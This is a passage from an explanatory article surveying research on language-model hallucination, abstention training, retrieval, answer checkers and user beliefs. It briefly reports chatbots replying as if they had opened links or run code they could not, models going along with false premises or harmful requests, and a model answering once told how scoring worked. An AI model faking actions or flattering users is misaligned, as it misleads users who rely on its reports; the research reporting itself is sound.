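| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
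| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The selected neurons did clearly better than randomly chosen ones in most tests, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than guessing on invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers. It also made them more likely to follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The neurons therefore seem to affect a general tendency to go along with the user, and hallucination may be one result. The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so this pattern begins in pretraining.

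Later studies tested whether the neurons can be used to detect errors across subjects. Many of these studies measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on one of six subjects and tested them on all six, using five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training but only 0.563 on a different one.

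This suggests there is no universal set of hallucination neurons, but the six tasks were very different from one another. They included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where errors are not much like invented facts. A detector may transfer better between sets of factual questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on one of three such sets scored between 0.63 and 0.87 on the others.

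Cavus and colleagues retested the original claims on two Gemma models with four billion parameters each. They confirmed that small groups of neurons can predict hallucinations. In Gemma 3 4B, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for general questions from the web.

They also confirmed that the neurons have a small effect as a group. Switching them off lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% in one model, and on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7% in the other. Accuracy may have fallen, even with the "hallucination neurons" off, because the models became more cautious and the researchers scored abstentions as wrong, or because the models became slightly less capable in general. The study did not test which explanation is correct.

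The re-examination did not support the idea that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had activity that rose and fell with that of a neuron outside the selected group (a correlation above 0.7). The selection method penalises every extra neuron, so it tends to keep one of two similar neurons and drop the other, and small accidents in the data can decide which. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, they got partly different neurons. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. The signal is probably spread over a larger group, from which the method picks a few representatives.

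### An early push to answer and a late correction

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model still answers when it contains signs that it should abstain. The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions either have no definite answer, come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or need a document that has been removed.

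Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens:

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin means the model is leaning towards an answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

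Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

The margin is a sum of contributions from different parts of the model, so the researchers could follow it from layer to layer. They identified the parts that had the most influence on the decision, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones.

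The total push towards answering grows over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ends up abstaining. When the model abstains, the total then falls sharply and ends below zero. When it wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then falls too little to change the outcome. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the total was still +3.25 at the end.

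Making the parts that favour abstaining up to three times as strong reduced the share of unanswerable questions on which the models leaned towards answering from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also raised the share of answerable questions on which they leaned towards abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate the wrong answers. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the parts that favour answering almost eliminated the needless abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction is too weak to reliably overcome the earlier push.

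Two of their results complicate this account. First, removing the parts that favour answering mostly made the models answer more, when this account predicts the opposite. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The margin also became worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these parts must carry information about the question as well as a push to answer. Second, the unaltered models favoured the wrong choice about as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. A general bias towards answering can't explain both kinds of mistake.

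The best evidence that the models fail to use information they contain comes from a small program that the researchers trained to read the contributions separately, before the model adds them together. The program chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin. Most of the improvement came from needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages imply that wrong decisions to answer fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%.

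### How useful is the signal?

These studies broadly agree that models often contain a usable sign that they lack the relevant information, but their answers don't reflect it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports similar evidence from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Simple detectors that read the model's internal activity can find invented names and other details in long answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty.

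However, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the signal mainly shows whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text so often links him with that city. The answer is false, but the model produces it in much the same way as it recalls a true fact.

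The researchers separated such errors from plain guesses by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the question. If this changed the model's answer probabilities a lot, the answer depended on what the model had learned about the name. Detectors that read Llama 3 8B's internal activity scored 0.91 to 0.93 on errors that did not depend strongly on the name, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on those that did.

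Errors based on learned associations made up 16% of that model's wrong answers overall, and about 29% of its wrong answers about the most popular subjects. The signal is therefore least reliable for the well-known people and places that users may ask about most. The Karpathy answer looks like this type of error, as do the mistakes in the last section where models confused Einstein with Fermi.

Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to abstain on examples of each type of error. It learned to abstain on 82% of new questions that led to plain guesses, but on only 33% of those that led to false associations. In many guesses about unfamiliar names, the model fails to act on a sign of ignorance, but there may be little such sign when a false association looks like knowledge.

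Even a clear signal doesn't always give researchers a way to control the model. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that Gemma 2 2B's internal activity perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as one about the capital of "Norlandia". Strange spellings can't fully explain this, because the activity also separated obscure real names from common ones. But when the researchers strengthened the pattern that separated invented things from real ones, the model declined to answer less often and made things up more often. Using a different pattern, based on the opening words of cautious replies, reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

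Ferrando and colleagues had made the same model abstain almost every time by turning up one feature. Galeone and colleagues tried this with a similar feature and saw no change in abstentions. However, their feature was in layer 22 of 26, while the best features in the earlier study were near the middle. By layer 22, it may be too late for the signal to influence the answer.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that, in seven models, strengthening or weakening the pattern that detects hallucinations never turned a wrong answer into a right one. But if a model never learned the fact, changing this pattern could not supply it, and the best possible result would be for the model to decline to answer.

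All this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and most of the others have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The leading models may work differently. However, GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the SimpleQA experiment is consistent with the same explanation, because a note about scoring was enough to make it answer questions it had sensibly declined to answer before.

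The results from Nguyen and colleagues have a further limit, because an unanswerable question is different from one whose answer the model doesn't know. If a passage doesn't contain the answer, a careful reader can see that it is missing. The question of Adam Kalai's birthday has an answer, and nothing in its wording shows that the model never learned it. The study did not test wrong answers to questions of this second kind, which make up most of the hallucinations in tests like SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

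## Can hallucination be reduced or eliminated?

Developers can make a chatbot hallucinate much less, but it usually then gives fewer correct answers or needs more computation. They mostly do this by giving the model documents to work from, training it to abstain, or checking its answers before a user sees them. Adjusting the model's internal signals is not yet a reliable method.

### Retrieval

Retrieval should help most with facts that a model never learned or had no room to store. A typical retrieval system ranks the passages it finds and gives the model only the best few.

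OpenAI has published results for the same tests with and without web search. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models, including several versions of GPT-5, and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five of them. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.8% to 5.9% | 0.6% to 4.5% |
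| LongFact-Objects | 1.1% to 9.6% | 0.8% to 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% to 37.7% | 1.0% to 5.7% |

Search made the largest difference on FActScore, which tests biographies, because biographies are full of arbitrary dates and places that models tend to guess. The best models made few errors even without search on the LongFact tests, which test long answers about concepts and objects. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Their error rates are for long answers, so they are not comparable with the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

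Retrieval can go wrong at every step, starting with the collection being searched. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his ruling in Mata v. Avianca as a warning to others. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both loaded the full text of the fake decision and added links to the cases it cited, some of which were also fake. They removed the text within a few days. A chatbot searching either database before then could have found the decision, quoted it accurately and still misled a lawyer.

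Even if the collection is sound, the search may return an outdated or irrelevant page. The model can also misread a good page, as Copilot seems to have done with the news of Pope Francis's death. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may guess. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with mistakes like miscounting the letters in a word, because they aren't caused by a missing fact.

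In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models five Wikipedia passages with every question and told them to answer only if they were confident. Llama 3 8B still answered an average of about 31% of questions incorrectly across three datasets. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it was wrong on 32% and right on only 20%. The averages don't show how often the passages lacked the answer and how often the model misused them.

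Specialised products have the same weaknesses. In *Hallucination Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents from the companies' own databases. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The companies have since changed their products, so these rates may not describe what a lawyer would get today, but they show that access to a good legal database did not prevent hallucination.

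### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, while the reward for abstaining, r, varied between experiments. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2, which is 65% when r is 0.3. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

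| Qwen-3-4B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Option to abstain, no extra training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained with r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Training cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also reduced right ones. The trained model gave 17.0 points fewer wrong answers and 17.4 points fewer right ones than the untrained model that could abstain. If wrong answers were subtracted from right ones, the two models would score almost the same. Someone choosing a medical treatment would probably still prefer the trained model, since a wrong answer could do far more harm than no answer. The test had only about 100 questions, so each of these figures could easily be off by several points.

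The right reward for abstaining also depends on the model. When Jha and colleagues used the same reward of 0.3 on Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model from IBM, it abstained on every question, which avoided errors but made it useless. With a reward of −0.25, it abstained on only 7% of questions and was wrong as often as it was right.

The smaller model had the opposite difficulty on open-ended mathematics problems and never learned to abstain through rewards alone. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. The training program samples several replies to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that if every sampled reply is an answer, raising the penalty for answering lowers all their rewards equally and teaches the model nothing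 about abstaining. Jha and colleagues got around this by first showing the model examples in which "I don't know" was the expected reply to a random 30% of questions. The model then abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Compared with the untrained model given the option to abstain, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the reward fit each question. Their method, CalibraRL, penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. It also adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the results of the model's other attempts at the same question. Abstaining earns about 0.44 points if three other attempts were all wrong, but loses 0.44 if all three were right, because the model probably could have answered.

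The next table compares training methods on Llama 3 8B, again with five retrieved passages per question. The percentages are calculated from the published averages for the three datasets.

| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| Reward of 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Reward of 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
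| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

The second row is direct evidence for a claim that the survey of public tests could not establish. Training with a binary reward almost eliminated abstention, and the model gave more right answers but many more wrong ones. A penalty for errors then reduced wrong answers by 26 points and right answers by 12, which is a good trade for most purposes. CalibraRL reduced both by another six points, but with Qwen2.5-7B it produced slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than the simple penalty.

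Training a model to abstain on some questions may not carry over to others. A version of Llama that Zhang and colleagues trained on trivia gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. Training a model on the missing facts isn't a dependable alternative. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and others in which further training on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them.

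Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, told them that a right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, and gave them a short list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a test that concentrates on obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from about 52 to 20 per hundred questions, and its right answers fell from about 45 to 36. A simpler rule, which kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better with this model. Of the answers it kept, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% of those given under the points and principles.

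Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable results. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

### How quickly can rates change?

Error rates in commercial models can drop a lot between versions. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own set of prompts designed to induce errors. At low reasoning effort, the error rate fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra. At maximum effort, it fell by 18 points between the two versions, to 4.3%.

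These figures don't show what caused the improvement. Extra reasoning clearly helps on these prompts, since both models made far fewer errors at maximum effort. But the newer model was also better at the same effort setting, so OpenAI must have changed something else, which could be the training data, the rewards or the design of the model. The newer model may also have abstained more often. It's also unclear why OpenAI's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose too, so the newer model wasn't simply declining questions that the older one answered correctly.

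Progress can also reverse within weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the version of 29 October made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On a set of health questions, the average reply became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length. The timing suggests that the change of style reduced accuracy, but OpenAI may have made other changes in the same update.

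### Checking answers before users see them

A system can also leave the model as it is and look for signs that a particular answer is unreliable. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The software samples several answers and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy in bits is:

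H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a model gives someone's birthday as "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July", all three answers mean the same thing, so they fall into one group and the entropy is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups, each with a third of the answers, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A method that compared only the wording would give both sets of answers the same score.

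When entropy is high, the model is probably guessing, and the software can withhold or flag the answer. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If a model always gives the same wrong date, the entropy is zero and the mistake gets through. A question with several correct answers can also cause a false alarm. Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 needs fewer samples, but it also loses some correct answers.

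Terven and colleagues instead trained a separate checker, which needs only the question and one proposed answer. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, labelled the 8,000 answers right or wrong, and trained an adapted copy of the model to predict the label. The system shows an answer only if the checker's estimate of its chance of being right is above a chosen target. In the main test the targets were 65% and 85%. Averaged over both, the results per hundred new trivia questions were:

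| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the target in its instructions | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Model's own estimate, adjusted for overconfidence | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained checker | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The trained checker let through many more correct answers than the model's own estimate did, and about as many errors. Most of the gain came at the stricter target, where the model's own estimate let through only two of 2,000 answers. With the checker, users would still get no answer to more than two-thirds of the questions, and would lose 19 correct answers per hundred compared with the model alone.

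The checker was less successful on NQ-Open, a set of questions based on Google searches. It approved fewer than 10% of the answers, and 43% of those were wrong. Since the targets required at least 65% to be right, the system would have scored better by never answering. The researchers had calibrated the checker only on trivia, and its estimates did not carry over to these questions. Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes, because the software compared answers with a list of accepted wordings. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the software had marked wrong were right. Correcting them brought the score on NQ-Open close to that of a system that always abstains, but not clearly above it.

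Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain, but the results varied between runs and were inconclusive. Those runs took 24 hours of computing, compared with two for the checker. The budgets and training data differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but a checker at least takes little computing to try.

Citation checkers instead compare the answer with an outside record. For a court case, the software looks up the name and the citation, which gives the volume and page where the decision appears. This easily catches an entirely invented case, but an invented name attached to the citation of a real, unrelated decision is harder to catch. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation, so a checker that tests only whether the link works would approve the fake case. Invented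 DOIs in research papers cause the same problem.

The software must search the full text of the decision to catch a false quotation. To catch a false description of what the court decided, it must interpret the decision, usually with another language model that can itself be wrong. Lexis is developing warnings that distinguish these four faults in cases that courts have already discussed. Checkers can save a lawyer time on the first three, but someone still has to read the case to catch the fourth.

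### Is hallucination inevitable?

None of these methods eliminates hallucination in a general chatbot, and some researchers argue that nothing can. The best-known argument is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). They treat the truth as a function that gives one correct reply to every possible input, and say a model hallucinates if even one of its replies differs from the correct one.

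The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. It numbers all the language models as model 1, model 2, model 3 and so on, and numbers all possible questions in the same way. It then defines a "truth" that disagrees with model 1 on question 1, with model 2 on question 2, and so on. If model 1 replies "blue" to question 1, for example, the correct reply is defined as "red". Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct reply to each question is also defined to differ from the replies of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

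The proof is valid, and it applies to any computer program, including one that reasons at length before it answers. But it shows only that for any list of models, it is possible to construct a set of correct answers that every model on the list will sometimes get wrong. Nothing in the proof connects that set to birthdays, case law or anything else people ask about. The proof also gives no error rate. A model could make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong in only a negligible share of its answers, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but they become extremely rare among large numbers.

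Because this definition of hallucination allows only one correct reply to each question, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct reply is something else. The definition is reasonable for showing that no program can answer every question correctly, but it is not what most people mean by hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. As long as its stored answers are true, it never states a falsehood. This does not contradict their proof about pretraining because the system, like a model that always abstains, is badly calibrated.

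A system that abstains on almost every question doesn't refute Xu and colleagues, because their definition counts an abstention as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. If only false statements count, the system never hallucinates. The two sides mostly disagree about whether an abstention is the same kind of failure as a falsehood. It plainly isn't for a user deciding whether to trust an answer, so Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether to call hallucination "inevitable".

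Their example is a much weaker guide to building a useful chatbot. The system avoids errors by never going beyond what its makers put into it, but people use chatbots because they can respond to questions nobody wrote down in advance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and others, which finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

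Asking a person to judge a model's statements during training could in principle reduce the conflict. Kalai and colleagues cite a method, analyzed by Hanneke and others in 2018, that uses such judgments to minimize hallucinations. The method needs a reasonable amount of data but an impractical amount of computation.

Existing products fall at different points between the calculator and the unrestrained guesser. Gemini 4 Argon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience is partly due to how often it abstains. Neither proof sets a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot that is allowed to abstain, so experiments are needed to find out how much breadth a developer must give up for a given level of reliability.

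## What do users think chatbots do, and can they spot the errors?

Some false answers get past every safeguard, so it often falls to the user to notice them. Many users have a mistaken idea of how those answers come about. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the public dataset, gives these results:

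| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Using a chatbot regularly apparently doesn't teach people how it works, perhaps because an answer looks the same on screen however the software produced it.

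Most people (86%) knew that chatbots are used to write text and answer questions. Only 39% knew that the systems learn by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote rules for writing and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

About half of respondents (51%) knew what "hallucination" means when applied to AI, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions overwhelm it. *How do people think AI works?* concludes that half the public doesn't know chatbots can make things up, but the question partly tests vocabulary, since someone can know that ChatGPT gets things wrong without knowing the word for it.

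### Is "guessing the next word" the right answer?

Next-word prediction is the best of the four options, but it leaves out retrieval. A respondent who had watched a chatbot search the web might reasonably have chosen the database option. "Guessing" also makes every answer sound equally doubtful, although a model is far more reliable on the capital of France than on an obscure person's birthday.

The database answer is still wrong on the most important point, because the model composes its reply even when it has a good page to work from, and it can misreport that page. People who expect an exact record have little reason to check for that kind of mistake. But the survey results don't show that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database trust them more, and knowing that chatbots predict the next word doesn't show anyone which answers are false.

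Whether a belief about a chatbot is mistaken can also depend on the product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot couldn't open web pages, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations. Out of 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, the researchers found 450 in which the user seemed to assume it could do such things, for example by pasting a link and asking for the contents.

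That is about 4%, but the researchers counted only eight easily recognised assumptions, and some users may have been testing the system. The replies are more worrying, because the chatbot clearly refused in only a minority of these conversations and sometimes replied as if it had done what the user wanted. Among the most common assumptions, clear refusals were rarest for the tasks that were easiest to fake convincingly. A user who got a fluent summary of a web page had no sign that the model had never opened it. Many chatbots can now open web pages, so the same request would often be sensible today.

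The users in Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues' *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) had a more accurate picture. The researchers watched 20 people, recruited at a London university, use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser, and interviewed them about it. Most thought Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results, which is close to what it does. Its on-screen messages, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", had helped them understand this.

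But they had mostly pictured how Copilot searches, not how it writes its answers. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed, but the random choice of tokens can still change it. They also tended to blame themselves when Copilot failed, assuming a better prompt would have worked. This is sometimes true, but a user who always thinks so will keep rewording questions that the model can't answer.

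### When the answer makes no sense

People can also interpret the same failure differently. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced meaningless replies. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models saw these replies as errors, while novices thought the model had acted of its own accord. To some participants, the polite assistant suddenly seemed like an unfamiliar "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to people.

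Experience therefore seems to help people interpret an obvious breakdown. It may help less with hallucinations in the usual sense, which are plausible, so neither group sees anything strange to interpret.

People may also judge a chatbot's knowledge as they would a person's. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on this habit. If a friend is fussy about grammar, we expect them to be good at constructing sentences too. This kind of inference works less well with a language model, whose strengths and weaknesses don't go together in the same way. A lawyer who can write a polished legal argument would not normally invent the cases it cites, but a chatbot can do both.

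### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge individual answers from language models. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, compared people's judgments with the models' internal probabilities. Across the main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

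The researchers measured two things. The first was calibration. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If people were 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those were right, the gap for that group would be 30 percentage points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the overall gap was about 29 points, mostly because people thought the model was more accurate than it was. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

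The second measure was AUROC, which here shows how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Model's internal probabilities | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Human raters may prefer detailed, convincing explanations, so post-training produces more of them. Or, once the model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

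The size of the overconfidence depends on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who was 85% confident in every answer would look badly overconfident on these questions, but well calibrated if the model were right 85% of the time. The AUROC scores are stronger evidence, because a person can't raise them by being equally more or less confident in every answer.

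Most participants also had no independent way to judge the answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Following the model was therefore a reasonable choice for people who knew little about the subject and had nothing else to consult.

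Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. A typical GPT-3.5 explanation had 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Confidence rose with length, but AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. Readers seem to have treated detail as a sign of accuracy, even though a model can produce as much detail for a false answer as for a true one.

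### Do warnings and expressions of doubt help?

The same experiments varied how certain the explanations sounded. People were least confident in an answer when the explanation said "I am not sure", more confident when it said "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it said "I am sure". This shows that people notice such phrases, but the phrases help only if they match how likely each answer is to be correct.

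Steyvers and colleagues therefore picked out the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with doubtful wording for low probabilities and confident wording for high ones. People were better calibrated in these cases and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected from existing ratings, the data don't show that a chatbot that hedged this way throughout a conversation would have the same effect. The matched wording also didn't help participants answer the questions correctly, because they knew which answers to doubt but not what the right ones were. Outside the experiment, a user with the same warning could look the answer up.

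A general warning is less useful because it doesn't tell the user which answers to check. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which beginning programmers assumed a model's code was correct even after being told it might contain bugs. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* and report that expressions of uncertainty do change how much people rely on a model. They also cite a 2024 study in which a language model helped people check claims but made their judgments worse when it was convincingly wrong.

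Müller and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how reliable an answer seems to its reader. They tested it on 193 people without professional AI experience, who wrote prompts meant to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated the answers an average of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for traceable sources, and 0.09 for presentation free of deception. So even people who were trying to cause errors rated the answers' accuracy mildly favourably on average. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so that rating may have been justified.

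### Can a chatbot judge its own performance?

Chatbots rarely display their internal probabilities, but a user can ask one how sure it is. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots' stated confidence is accurate. They compared people with several chatbots in five studies, with tasks that included predicting American football results, naming quick sketches and answering trivia questions. In the three later studies, participants predicted their scores before the task and estimated them again afterwards, without seeing the results.

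One study used 22 trivia questions that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Each had two possible answers, so random guessing would get 11 right. The table gives averages for 110 people and for 100 runs of each chatbot.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
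| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

ChatGPT and Gemini overestimated their scores both before and after the task, and Gemini's second estimate was worse than its first. Sonnet underestimated its score. The most extreme result was for the sketches, where Gemini recognised an average of 0.9 out of 20 but afterwards estimated 14.4.

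The full results are more mixed than the university's announcement, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Haiku's estimates improved after the task in both trivia studies, and Sonnet's improved in one. For the people in the table, the average estimate moved further from their true average score, although the typical size of their individual errors hardly changed. Across all the studies, the chatbots estimated their total scores more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as accurately in four and less accurately in seven.

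Users usually need to know whether a particular answer is right, so Cash and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating on each question. On the trivia questions in the table, the chatbots' ratings had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and people's had 0.50. On the sketches, the AUROCs for ChatGPT, Gemini and people were all between 0.74 and 0.79, although Gemini got so few sketches right that its figure means little. The usefulness of the ratings therefore depends heavily on the task. The trivia questions were also unusually awkward. Bittel quotes Daniel Oppenheimer as saying that a chatbot asked for London's population would have searched the web, answered perfectly and been rightly confident.

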